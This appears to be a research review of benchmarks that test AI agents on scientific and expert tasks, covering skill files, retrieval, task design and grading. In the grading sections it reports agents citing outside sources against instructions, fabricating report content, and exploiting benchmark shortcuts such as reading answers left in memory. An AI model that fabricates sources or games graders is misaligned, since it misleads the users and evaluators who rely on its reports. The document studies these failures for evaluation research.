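Researchers can test whether agents fail because they lack domain knowledge by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without expert knowledge. If the agent scores higher with the knowledge, lacking it was part of the difficulty.

A score that stays the same is harder to interpret, because the agent may already have had the knowledge, it may have been unable to use it, or the advice may have been poor. If the advice was complete and correct, the remaining failures probably come from poor execution or some other missing ability.

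Many of these experiments supply the knowledge in a skill file, in practice a folder with a page of instructions and sometimes scripts or reference documents. The agent usually sees only its name and a short description at first, and opens the file if it seems useful.

### Gains from human-written skill files

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) tested agents with and without skill files on 87 tasks from eight areas, including natural science, finance and software engineering. Contributors proposed 400 tasks, each with instructions, data, a reference solution and automatic tests. They estimated that 81 of the 87 accepted tasks would take a specialist at least an hour. The instructions never mention the skill files, so the agent has to decide whether to use them. The files must apply to a class of tasks, and an automatic check looks for leaked answers.

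The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and harness three times on each task in each condition. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.1. The average success rate was 33.9% without the files and 50.5% with them, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. Every combination improved, by amounts ranging from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1. GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands harness had the best score, 67.3% with the files, up from 51.5% without them.

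The gain was 28.8 points in natural science and 11.6 in software engineering. The first version of the benchmark, from February 2026, reported results for 84 tasks in 11 areas and only seven combinations of model and harness. In that version, the gain was 4.5 points in software engineering and 51.9 in healthcare, which is no longer a separate area. The gain may be smaller in software because models already know more about programming than about other fields, but the tasks and files also differ between areas.

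In one task, agents use US government streamflow records to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without the skill file, agents used simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and succeeded in one of 54 runs. The file gives the government's standard method, the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, and the Python functions that fit it. With the file, agents succeeded in 37 of 54 runs.

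Some files contain more knowledge of software than of a profession. In a task about sales data, agents loaded the data correctly but couldn't create an Excel pivot table from Python. Instructions for creating one raised the success rate from 1.9% to 40.7%. The largest gain, 92.6 points, was on a software engineering task.

### Other explanations for the gains

The average gain probably overstates what skill files would add to ordinary work, because reviewers rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance. Li and colleagues also chose the files from the top quarter of public skill files. The chosen files averaged 10.1 out of 12 on the researchers' quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public files in general.

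How closely a file matches its task also matters. The researchers examined the ten tasks with the largest gains and found that some files gave details that the automatic tests check, such as the exact output format. An agent could understand the science and still fail without such a detail. Other files contain working scripts, so the agent doesn't have to write the code. The 16.6 points therefore measure the combined value of expertise, formatting advice and finished code.

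The experiment had no control with irrelevant text of the same length, so some of the gain might come from adding text of any kind. Length alone is unlikely to explain it, though, because the five tasks with the longest files gained 0.7 points on average, while groups with shorter files gained 14.5 to 21.5.

The average also understates how useful the skill files are, because agents opened them in only about 73% of the runs that provided one.

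Scores fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, which could easily be chance. After reading some of the runs, the researchers suggest that some files led agents to use methods that were too elaborate or software they couldn't debug.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, called for other benchmarks to replicate SkillsBench's first results. An experiment on software development has since found a much smaller effect.

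### Skill files for software development

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 98 skill files about software development for *SWE-Skills-Bench* and created ten programming requests for each file. They ran every request with and without its file on four combinations of model and harness. On average, agents passed 76.6% of the automatic checks without the files and 76.9% with them. In an earlier version with 49 files and one model, the files raised the share of tasks completed by 1.2 percentage points.

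Four of the 98 files raised scores significantly, two lowered them significantly, and the other 92 had no significant effect. Even if no file had an effect, 98 tests at the 5% level would produce about five significant results. The two largest effects are more convincing because they appeared in all four combinations. A file about Viper, a library that reads a program's settings, raised scores by 17.7 points. Without the file, agents used Viper in only half of their runs and often wrote their own fragile code instead. A file about asyncio, a Python tool for running tasks concurrently, lowered scores by 17.0 points.

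Skill files can also hurt performance by supplying a good example that doesn't fit the task. One task required four workflow files in a folder called "ci". Without a skill file, Claude Haiku 4.5 put them there and passed all 16 checks. With the skill file, it copied a template that used a different folder and failed 14 of the 16.

Han and colleagues derived the requests from the files, so a lack of relevance can't explain the tiny average gain. More likely, the agents already knew how to do most of the work. Unlike this benchmark, SkillsBench selected tasks on which guidance was likely to help. Not knowing the procedure therefore explains many failures on tasks that were hard for agents without guidance, but SkillsBench can't show how common such tasks are.

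### Skill files written by agents

Li and colleagues found that skill files written by agents lowered success rates by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points compared with using no files. They asked agents in three harnesses to write skill files for a task, then had a fresh agent attempt the task with those files. The result suggests that human experts may still need to supply procedure.

The first version of SkillsBench attributed a similar result to a lack of expertise that only humans could reliably provide. A later audit of selected runs found other causes. In 10 of 12 runs from two harnesses, the agent never looked at the generated files. In another harness, writing the file sometimes left no room to finish the task.

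Agents do much better when they can test and revise their skill files. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used practice versions of 83 SkillsBench tasks, with the same structure but different data. For each task, one agent wrote a skill file, watched other agents use it on the practice version, and revised it in response to their failures. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.8% with the finished files, compared with 43.6% with human-written files and 29.9% with none.

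In October, *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took this further by having the agent improve its own instructions for writing skill files. For each task, the agent examines failed practice runs, proposes a change, tests it, and submits it to a separate reviewing agent. It can write up to four drafts before choosing one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 60.7% with the optimised files, 56.4% with human-written files and 45.5% with none. When the files were optimised without the improved instructions, the model scored 55.9%, about the same as with the human-written ones.

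The optimised files did not win everywhere:

| Area (number of tasks) | No file | Human-written file | Optimised file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (14) | 40.0% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| Cybersecurity (7) | 51.4% | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| Natural science (14) | 50.0% | 67.1% | 57.1% |
| Finance and economics (9) | 28.9% | 37.8% | 26.7% |
| Office work (14) | 68.6% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Media production (9) | 55.6% | 68.9% | 84.4% |
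| Industrial and physical systems (11) | 23.6% | 41.8% | 47.3% |
| Mathematics (5) | 36.0% | 40.0% | 92.0% |
| All (83) | 45.5% | 56.4% | 60.7% |

Without the five mathematics tasks, the overall lead would shrink from 4.3 points to about 1.3. Natural science is the only area where human-written files also scored higher when the researchers changed the model or the harness, but the leads were only 2.8 and 1.5 points. With 14 tasks and five runs of each, a 1.5-point lead amounts to about one run out of 70.

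These results show that agents don't need human experts to write out each procedure. They don't show that agents can do without experts, because the optimising agent could read the tests and reference solutions for its practice tasks. One task was to export the parts of a 3D scene. The agent read the program that generated the correct answers and learned that each part belongs to the nearest named group above it. It put that rule and a script in the skill file, and the number of successful runs rose from zero to five out of five.

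A laboratory working on an open question has no such answer program. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only where a program can reliably grade the results. For tasks that a program can grade, an expert could write tests instead of instructions, which may or may not be less work.

Even with the tests available, the optimising agent did not recover everything that human authors had supplied. Tao and colleagues separately examined tasks on which GPT-6 Luna always failed alone but succeeded at least 40% of the time with a human-written file. With the optimised files, it succeeded on those tasks only 29.2% of the time. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the optimised files, because the tasks were selected partly for how well the human-written files did on them.

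### Expert advice in ScienceAgentBench

In 2024, ScienceAgentBench tested how expert advice affected agents that were much worse at carrying it out. Subject experts provided up to three pieces of knowledge for each of its 102 tasks, such as a formula, an explanation of a term or an example of how to use a software package. Chen and colleagues ran the models in three set-ups. In direct prompting, the model wrote a program without being able to run it. In self-debug, it could run the program and correct it. In OpenHands, it worked as a full agent with a command line and a web browser.

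The table gives success rates without and then with the expert knowledge, counting the best of three attempts at each task.

| Model | Direct prompting | Self-debug | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.9% → 4.9% | 13.7% → 16.7% | 6.9% → 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.9% → 2.9% | 14.7% → 13.7% | 5.9% → 8.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 13.7% → 16.7% | 23.5% → 27.5% | 9.8% → 13.7% |
| GPT-4o | 11.8% → 10.8% | 22.6% → 23.5% | 19.6% → 27.5% |
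| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.7% → 21.6% | 32.4% → 34.3% | 21.6% → 24.5% |
| o1-preview | 34.3% → 31.4% | 42.2% → 41.2% | – |

Expert knowledge raised ten of the 17 scores and lowered seven. GPT-4o in OpenHands solved eight more tasks with it, but no other score changed by more than four tasks. Self-debug, which lets a model run and correct its program, made a much bigger difference. Across the five models tested in all three set-ups, it raised the average score without expert knowledge from 10.6% to 21.4%. Adding expert knowledge to self-debug raised the average by only another 1.8 points.

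One reason for the small gains is that the experts often recommended specialist software that the models didn't know how to use. Extra knowledge does little for an agent that can't program well enough to apply it. With the advice, a model might write a more suitable program that crashed instead of a simpler one that ran. In self-debug, the share of GPT-4o's programs that ran successfully fell from 83.3% to 71.6%.

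These models are more than two years old, and newer ones seem to make better use of expert procedure. All 18 combinations in SkillsBench improved, though its tasks favoured skill files. Developers have also built support for skill files into their harnesses. But in the experiment on scientific software described earlier, Xu and colleagues found no clear gain from extra scientific guidance for either of two 2026 models.

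### Knowledge questions with and without retrieval

The reverse experiment gives a search tool to a model answering knowledge questions. LitQA2, part of LAB-Bench, asks about biological findings that are usually found in only one paper. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested four open-weight models on it, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. The models answered first from memory and then with PaperQA2, a tool for searching a collection of papers. With the tool, they had to write their own search queries and work out the answer from the results.

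Retrieval greatly raised the scores. Of the LAB-Bench tests that Meta used, LitQA2 was the only one on which any model matched or beat human experts. A low LitQA2 score from memory is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model would do with access to the literature.

However, searching was fairly easy in Meta's test because the collection contained every paper needed to answer the questions, and each question specified what to look for. But in LABBench2, scores fell when models had to find the source themselves.

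### Which parts of expertise an agent can look up

The LitQA2 result supports an argument against combined benchmarks. If an agent can look up whatever it doesn't know, its model doesn't need to store domain expertise, and a test of general agent skills should be enough. For example, the standard method for estimating flood risk is public, so an agent that searched for how US government hydrologists do it could probably have found the distribution that the skill file recommended. SkillsBench also lets task authors cut off internet access, so some of the gains may come from knowledge that agents could have found online.

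The argument is strongest for facts, formulas and software instructions, because the agent usually recognises that it needs them. The right method is harder to look up. In the flood task, an agent that judges a simple threshold good enough has no reason to search for a better method. The first version of SkillsBench reported this problem on manufacturing and finance tasks, where models often failed to recognise that they needed specialised knowledge.

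ScienceAgentBench provides some evidence that access to search isn't enough. The agents in OpenHands always had a web browser, but GPT-4o solved 28 tasks with expert knowledge and only 20 without it. GPT-4o was also the only model that used the browser to learn more about the experts' advice, so the advice may have helped partly by giving it something to search for. Newer agents are better at searching, but in SkillsBench they left the skill files unopened in about 27% of runs, even though the files were on the same computer.

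An agent also has to judge whether the information it finds fits the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a good template for its workflow files but put them in the wrong folder. In a SkillsBench task about earthquakes, an agent used the correct distance formula but the wrong point on the edge of a tectonic plate, and its answer was off by 316 kilometres.

Noticing bad data may be the hardest part to replace with search, because often nothing prompts the agent to look. One SkillsBench task is to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. A skill file written by an agent gave the scan's coordinates in millimetres and included a script to convert them. In both runs that used the file, the agent ran the script without checking the units, and its answer was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later accepted the millimetre reading as well, so the units were open to interpretation.

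Experts can write down some of this judgement too. The human-written file for the same task warns against assuming millimetres. In the invented blood-sample case, a skill file could tell the agent to check the sex-linked genes first, so the agent would not need to suspect a swap. This works only for problems the file's author thought of, and a real dataset may have others.

An experiment would test the look-up argument directly if it compared agents given no help, web search only, or an expert's skill file. Li and colleagues say future work needs a similar control, in which agents get only retrieved documentation. If the look-up argument is right, an agent with web search would catch the swap in the blood-sample case about as often as one with the expert's file.

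## How tasks that need both are built and graded

To test the look-up argument, or any other claim about expertise and agent skill together, researchers need tasks that require both. Some researchers write agent tasks with expert content, some add tools and a working environment to existing science questions, and others keep knowledge and agent tests separate and report the results together.

### Three ways of combining the tests

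Terminal-Bench-Science keeps the format of an agent benchmark, and experts supply the content. *COMPOSITE-Stem* (2026) does the same with 70 terminal tasks in physics, biology, chemistry and mathematics, written by faculty members, applied scientists and doctoral-level researchers. In *OSWorld-Science* (2026), agents work with professional scientific software.

Success on such a task shows that the agent could do that piece of work, but failure is harder to interpret because it could come from missing knowledge or poor execution. Good tasks are also scarce. For SciWorkBench, Zhang and colleagues received 647 candidate tasks and kept 98 after automatic checks, reviews by independent experts and trial runs with agents.

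Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SciAgentGym*, started from existing questions instead. They used five collections, including GPQA, and built 1,780 tools for the calculations, plots and database searches that such questions call for. They chose the tasks in four stages:

1. They gathered about 5,000 candidates.
2. They had four leading models attempt each one, and dropped those that the models got right more than half the time on average.
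3. They ran the rest in the new environment and kept only those that produced a complete, valid solution.
4. They had experts confirm that each remaining task needed several steps of reasoning.

This left 259 tasks, most of them with several sub-questions, and an agent passes a task only if it gets every sub-question right. In one task, the agent has to choose which of four molecules is the best rod-shaped fit for a binding pocket. It has to calculate each molecule's shape and compare the results, but the question includes the formula for a good fit.

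Access to tools raised GPT-5's success rate from 32.3% to 41.3%, and the average across 19 models from 23.3% to 28.3%. Because the questions stay the same, this design isolates the effect of tools better than comparing two benchmarks would. However, the gain is probably larger than it would have been on the original 5,000 questions, since the filter removed questions that models already answered well. The design also doesn't test whether an agent can handle messy data or choose a suitable kind of analysis, because the questions are already well defined and the agent sees only the tools relevant to its task.

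Shen and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on records of tool use. Training on general tools, such as web search and calendars, lowered its success rate from 23.4% to 18.5%. Training on physics tools alone raised it to 28.2% and also improved results in chemistry and materials science. Each change is only about a dozen tasks, so chance may explain part of it. Still, the results suggest that practice with general tools doesn't automatically carry over to scientific ones.

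Keeping knowledge tests and agent tests separate is cheaper and can help explain a failure. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, built Corral, a test framework in which agents work in eight domains. They also wrote questions for each domain about the facts and inferences an agent would need. Two of the three models they tested lacked most of the knowledge needed to plan chemical syntheses or to work out a molecule's structure from its spectra, which is at least one clear explanation for a low agent score in those domains.

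In a statistical model of success on the agent tasks, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the harness for only 1.5%. But the analysis covered only three models, so it can't separate reasoning ability from the other differences between them. Its two harnesses were also simple, whereas switching between Claude Code and Codex changed some SciWorkBench scores by about 15 points.

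Separate scores on knowledge tests and agent tests can't show whether a model will use its knowledge at the right moment in a long task. Merging the scores into a single number, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, can hide a missing ability.

### A robot task from start to finish

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes three molecular biology tasks that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio uses to test agents. In one, the agent writes a program that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA. In another, it designs DNA fragments that a laboratory could order and join. The third tests an ability that could be misused, and the paper withholds the task's prompt.

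The robot moves small amounts of liquid between the wells of a plastic plate. The prompt describes the robot and its attachments and gives the location of each liquid, the amounts, and the DNA concentrations. The agent must write a script that carries out Gibson assembly, a standard technique for joining DNA. It can read the reagent kit's manual, search the web, run Python and other commands, and try its script in the robot manufacturer's simulator. Its instructions are to run the simulator and correct any errors before submitting.

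The agent has to turn the manual's general procedure into volumes for these samples and write code that the robot accepts. A wrong name for a type of plate will stop the script. A program then checks whether the script loads the right equipment, transfers the right volumes and incubates the mixture correctly. The agent gets partial credit for each criterion it meets.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists who had a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, at least one year of laboratory work with DNA and at least two years of Python. The biologists could use the internet but not AI. They spent 175 hours on the three tasks and averaged 0.20 out of 1 on the robot task, 0.33 on fragment design and 0.22 on the dual-use task. The researchers ran eight models ten times on each task. The models' averages ranged from 0.51 to 1.00 on the robot task and from 0.70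 to 1.00 on fragment design. Several models refused the dual-use task, but those that attempted it also beat the experts' average.

The experts' averages are a poor guide to what a good molecular biologist can do. The published figures for fragment design are consistent with one expert getting full marks, four scoring about 0.75 and the other seven scoring zero. If so, the median expert scored zero, so it means little that every model beat the median.

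Several conditions probably held the experts down:

- **Time.** The limit was five hours per task, and 175 hours works out at almost five hours per attempt.
- **Coding.** Some experts made programming errors. For fragment design, a biologist would normally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand instead of writing a script.
- **Instructions.** The experts' prompt for the robot task didn't mention the simulator. Liu and colleagues also revised the agents' prompts repeatedly to get the best performance, while the experts had an older version, though it contained more hints.
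- **Incentives.** The experts earned $200 per task for reasonable effort, whatever their score, and got no early feedback on their mistakes.

The comparison therefore shows that the models were much better at this kind of task under these conditions, but not that they were better at molecular biology in general.

Liu and colleagues also ran scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high on a real robot, a different model from the one in the benchmark. The AI was given webcam photographs of the equipment, and a person told it what was in each well. Whenever a script failed to compile, the person pasted the error message back and asked for a correction. Sequencing confirmed that the DNA was correctly assembled in all three attempts.

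Three successes out of three could come from a true success rate as low as about 37%. The AI also did better here than in the simulated task, probably because the person kept returning errors until the script ran. When it worked alone, it hadn't always tested its scripts thoroughly. The experiment confirms that its scripts could produce real DNA, but a person did part of the agent's job. To check the automatic grader too, the researchers would need to run both passing and failing scripts on the robot.

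### Requirements and how to test them

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for a sound agent benchmark. The first, task validity, is that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. The second, outcome validity, is that the grader passes the work if and only if the task is complete.

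For a combined benchmark, task validity means that neither expertise nor agent skill alone is enough to complete a task. The table lists tests for this, along with other requirements, several of them adapted from the checklist in the same paper.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| The task needs expertise | Skilled people from outside the field fail under conditions in which experts succeed |
| The task needs agent skill | A model fails when it must answer in one reply without tools, but can succeed with them |
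| The task is possible | A reference solution passes the grader |
| There is no shortcut | An agent that does nothing, or never opens the data, scores close to zero |
| The answer is unpublished | Neither a web search nor a model working from memory produces it |
| The data are realistic | Practitioners recognise the files, faults included, as the kind they work with |
| The score is stable | Repeated runs give similar results, and the builders publish the spread |
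| Costs are comparable | Every system works under the same stated limits on time, money and steps |
| The score has a reference point | People of stated training attempt the same tasks under the same conditions |

GPQA tested whether its questions require expertise by comparing experts with skilled non-experts. ABC-Bench had no non-expert group. Its agents had the kit manual and some of its experts struggled with Python, so a good programmer who knew no biology might have beaten the experts on the robot task, which would mean the task mainly tests programming. Testing for expertise requires both groups, because a task that experts and non-experts both fail may be too hard or badly written.

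SciAgentGym tests models with and without tools. Models solved 23.3% of its tasks on average without tools, which shows that some of the tasks fail the requirement. A model that fails without tools may still need only a calculator, so a stricter test would let it write one program but not see the result, as direct prompting did in ScienceAgentBench.

Agent benchmarks often allow shortcuts. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and outcome validity in seven. An agent could get 100% on SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, without completing any task. In KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, the correct answers remained in the processor's memory, where an agent could read them.

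Agents can help find such faults before release. In *AutoSciBench* (2026), agents attempt draft science tasks, and the system uses records of their attempts to close shortcuts and make the tasks depend more on re-examining raw data. Average accuracy on the resulting tasks was 22.4 percentage points lower than on human-curated ones in computational biology and 25.5 points lower in materials science. The resulting tasks also got higher quality ratings on average, which makes faulty tasks a less likely explanation for the lower accuracy.

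Realistic data with unpublished answers is hard to find, because the best-documented real datasets usually come with a published paper. TruthInsightBench hides the source paper from the agent but can't rule out that it was in the model's training data. SciWorkBench takes some of its data from private research projects, which avoids the problem but makes the tasks harder for outsiders to check.

Corral shows why repeated runs matter. On two kinds of chemistry problem, an agent's chance of succeeding on all of four to six runs fell below 5%. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would do about as badly, succeeding four times in a row only 6% of the time, so its single-run score would give a laboratory little warning of how unreliable it is over repeated runs.

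Human baselines are often missing. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) follows the checklist closely, with a hidden test set, a separate evaluator and published variation between runs, but identifies the lack of a human baseline as its main gap. *Buildrix* (2026), a building-engineering benchmark, studies human performance, expert guidance and the clarity of the request on the same real tasks. Its builders knew of no other benchmark that did all three.

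### Grading by program, rubric and model

A grading program gives the same work the same grade every time, but the grade can be wrong if the program's checks are flawed. According to Zhu and colleagues, incomplete tests made 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard incorrect. Programs can also reject good work. For example, if the stored gene list assumes that the labels of two mislabelled blood samples were corrected, a program can reject a good analysis that leaves both samples out.

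A rubric can give credit for either choice. One criterion might require a warning about the two samples, and another a justification for how they were handled. Having experts check reports against each criterion is slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a language model as the judge.

Zhang and colleagues rate how well each method suits three kinds of scientific task. The ratings are their own judgement, not measurements.

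| Type of task | Exact match | Program | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | High | High | Medium |
| Structured calculation | Low | High | Medium |
| Scientific workflow | Low | Medium | High |

The table reflects a trade-off between realistic tasks and certain grading. The closer a task comes to real research, the more kinds of good answer the grader has to accept, and the harder it is to be sure that a mark is right. SecureBio chose certainty for ABC-Bench, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge its main limitation, which is that agents can do most of the work by writing code. SciWorkBench has more realistic tasks and relies on a model judge to grade them.

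Some model judges now agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas, and their scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, while a weaker judge, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts chose the better of two automated research reports. The model judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 58% of the time.

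But that is a low standard, because two people choosing at random would agree on half of the pairs, and a correlation of 0.57 means that one expert's scores account for only about a third of the variation in another's. In *InsightPro*, agreement was lowest on soundness, which matters a great deal in deciding whether to believe a result.

Model judges agree with experts more closely on average scores than on single pieces of work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared how a model judge and two experts scored agents' predictions about experiments. The correlations were 0.59 and 0.72 for individual records but 0.86 and 0.92 for each model's average score. A model judge may therefore be good enough to rank agents even if scientists can't rely on it to check whether a particular report is sound.

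Averaging reduces random errors but leaves any consistent bias. In SciWorkBench, GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex was both the judge and the top-scoring agent, 0.07 points ahead of Claude Opus 5. The judge didn't see the agents' names, but it could still have favoured work that resembled its own, and the lead was so small that even a slight preference could have decided first place.

Using several judges doesn't necessarily solve this. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that models can agree with one another more than they agree with people. Five judges reached 88% of the agreement found among humans on a fairly objective rating of task quality, but only 58% and 66% on two more subjective ratings.

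How well a judge works also depends on the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found correlations between judges and experts ranging from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. Builders therefore need to test a judge on their own tasks.

### Polished reports with fabricated content

Asthana and colleagues used both exact checks and expert graders for their 70 consulting tasks. They applied about 15 yes-or-no checks to each response, and a former consultant from a major firm scored it from 0 to 3 on each of five criteria. A response was acceptable only if it passed at least 80% of the checks, averaged at least 2.5 on the criteria and got no zeros.

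OpenAI's o3-deep-research produced 11 acceptable responses out of 70, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced nine each. Yet o3-deep-research scored 61.4 out of 100 on a measure that averages the checks and the expert grades, a score that alone could easily lead readers to expect more than one usable report in six.

A report's format was a weak guide to its factual accuracy. The two criteria had a correlation of 0.45, the lowest of any pair. Claude got a zero for data integrity on 22 tasks, twice as often as for format. One task, about delivery riders in India, required agents to use only the supplied files, but Claude cited outside web pages, including a data sheet for an electronic component and two programming questions. The pages exist, so a program that checked only whether the links worked would have passed them.

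A technical fault may have caused some of this fabrication. The graders' comments suggest that Claude hadn't read the supplied files in 27 of its 70 responses, though the count is approximate because a language model sorted the comments. The three systems are also well behind current ones, so their failure rates shouldn't be applied to newer agents. But a benchmark that rewarded presentation without checking the sources would still have the same weakness in grading.

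### Results without scientific reasoning

An agent can also reach a correct result by a poor route. Ríos-García and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times in Corral. Some of the tasks there follow a known procedure, such as simulating a material. Others require the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the ions in a solution by adding reagents and watching for changes.

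To study how the agents reasoned, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a sample of the records and label the steps where an agent stated a hypothesis, gathered evidence, ran a test or changed its mind. In 68% of these records, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it. Agents revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%.

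Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that scores based on outcomes can't detect these failures. That is true of any score that ignores the steps an agent took, but the labels don't measure how much harm the failures did. Agents left evidence unused most often on the procedural tasks (82% of records), where they also did best. Many results in a routine procedure may need no response, and an agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to revise it. Without records of human scientists labelled in the same way, it is hard to know what a good rate would be.

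A second experiment gives stronger evidence of a problem. The researchers started agents partway through a task by giving them steps from an earlier successful run. One or two steps were enough to raise success on procedural tasks, such as training a model to predict material properties. On tasks that required hypotheses or a long search, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution, so getting started wasn't their only difficulty.

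The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, all more than a year old, so newer agents may reason differently. Labelling their routes with Corral's method could still show whether they do.

### Grading evidence without an answer key

Open research has no answer key, and a grader that compares an agent's report with a published finding may give no credit for a different but well-supported one. *TruthInsightBench* tries to grade the evidence instead. Each of its 40 tasks gives the agent a neutral research goal and data from a published study, without the study's conclusions. A model judge then scores each of the agent's claims on 29 items, grouped under six headings. For most items, only analyses that the agent actually ran count.

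The last column shows the share of the available points that four agents earned, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as their model.

| What the judge looks for | Points | Share earned |
|---|---|---|
| A traceable path from data to claim | 45 | 78–81% |
| A result that survives changes in data or method | 15 | 9–14% |
| Controls and tests of rival explanations | 15 | 11–16% |
| Confirmation on independent data | 10 | Under 1% |
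| Something new | 10 | 83–87% |
| A future test that could overturn the claim | 5 | 29–33% |

One chemistry task illustrates the low rows. The data contain sharp spikes that look like a new physical effect but could come from the method used to fill in values between measurements. A careful researcher would check whether the spikes remained with another method. The agents rarely ran such checks on any task.

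Their overall scores, from 58.4 to 60.3 out of 100, understate this weakness. The scoring is again compensatory, since a claim could earn 55 points for being traceable and new without any controls or robustness tests. The benchmark also still relies partly on answer keys, because up to 10 points of each task's score depend on matching the source study's findings.

The evidence about agents is preliminary because each agent attempted each task once, the model they shared ran with its reasoning mode off, and nobody had yet compared the judge's scores with those of experts. Some tasks also supplied only one block of data, which made results hard to confirm independently.

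A judge without an answer key also has to identify which checks an analysis needs. In the blood-sample case, it could credit an agent that checked the sex-linked genes and reported the swapped labels. If another agent skipped that check, its analysis could still be traceable from the data to the wrong gene list. The judge would miss the absence of this important control unless it questioned the labels itself.

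## What combined benchmarks have found

Scores on combined benchmarks vary widely. In November 2026, the best model earned 84.5% of the available credit on a set of drug-discovery cases. Two months earlier, the best model on a set of genetics problems solved 37.1% of them. Readers can learn little from these scores without knowing where the tasks came from, how the builders graded them and whether the builders kept only tasks that models failed.

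OpenAI built GeneBench, GeneBench-Pro, LifeSciBench and BioBasicsBench, four of the main combined benchmarks in biology. It also tests its own models on them, so it has an interest in the results.

### Genetics problems with simulated data

*GeneBench* (Li and Ho, April 2026) has 103 problems in genetics and neighbouring fields. The agent gets data files, a short description of the study and a quantity to estimate, but no instructions on how to estimate it. A program marks an answer correct if it is close enough to the true value, and gives no partial credit.

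One problem concerns LDL cholesterol, the kind that doctors try to lower. A study has invited 520 people, and the agent must find which of 60 genetic variants is most strongly linked to LDL and how much each copy of it changes a person's level. The answer has to describe everyone invited, as if none of them took cholesterol-lowering drugs. The files contain three complications:

- **Treatment.** Some people take statins, which lower their measured LDL. The files give an earlier, untreated measurement for 100 people, and the agent has to use these to estimate untreated levels for the others.
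- **Attendance.** Only some of those invited came for the blood test, and people with high LDL were more likely to come. The agent has to give extra weight to the kinds of people who tended to stay away.
- **Faulty variants.** Two of the 60 variants have bad data, and the agent has to drop them.

The correct answer is variant 42, which raises LDL by 9.96 milligrams per decilitre per copy. Agents usually dropped the faulty variants, and their more common mistakes were relying on a rougher cholesterol measurement instead of reconstructing the untreated level, or treating the absent people as ordinary missing data.

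Li and Ho call a choice a decision point if a plausible mistake there would lead to a clearly different answer. Their problems have 3 to 13 decision points, with a median of 6.

Li and Ho simulated all the data because real data often allow several defensible analyses. Suppose a real dataset requires six decisions, and at each one a careful analyst has a 10% chance of making a reasonable choice that the test's builders did not foresee. The grader would then pass only 0.9^6, or 53%, of careful analyses. With simulated data, the builders know how the numbers were generated and can check that each plausible mistake gives a wrong answer. However, Li and Ho acknowledge that simulated files lack the gaps in documentation and odd irregularities of a real study. ResearchClawBench has the opposite tradeoff because it takes its 40 tasks from published papers that the agent cannot see.

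*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, June 2026) is a harder version with 129 problems. Li and Ho dropped three of the original problems because of fatal flaws, substantially redesigned 54 and added 29. Eleven outside experts reviewed 82 of the final problems and found some serious faults. In one case, the reference solution incorrectly implemented the standard method being tested, so a correct analysis could have been marked wrong. In another, the grader rejected a defensible way of handling uncertainty. Li and Ho repaired these problems, but the other 47 problems had no outside review, and some of the agents' remaining failures may come from similar faults.

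GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of attempts, or 31.5% in its more expensive Pro mode, but only 3.7% with reasoning turned off. The best model from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 16.0%.

Nobody knows how often human experts would pass. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026), reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours. But the reviewers could read a full description of each problem's design, and their time estimate doesn't measure how many experts would get it right.

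### Laboratory decisions and other work in biology

*LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, covers a wider range of work, from designing DNA constructs to judging whether a drug candidate is ready for human trials. The 173 scientists who wrote its 750 tasks each had a PhD and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. In one task, the model gets a map of gene activity in a slice of cervical tumour and has to recommend the one or two most promising targeted treatments.

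Experts also wrote a rubric for each task, with 25 criteria on average. A response passes if it earns at least 70% of the points. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, had the best pass rate, 36.1%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 25.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 23.6%.

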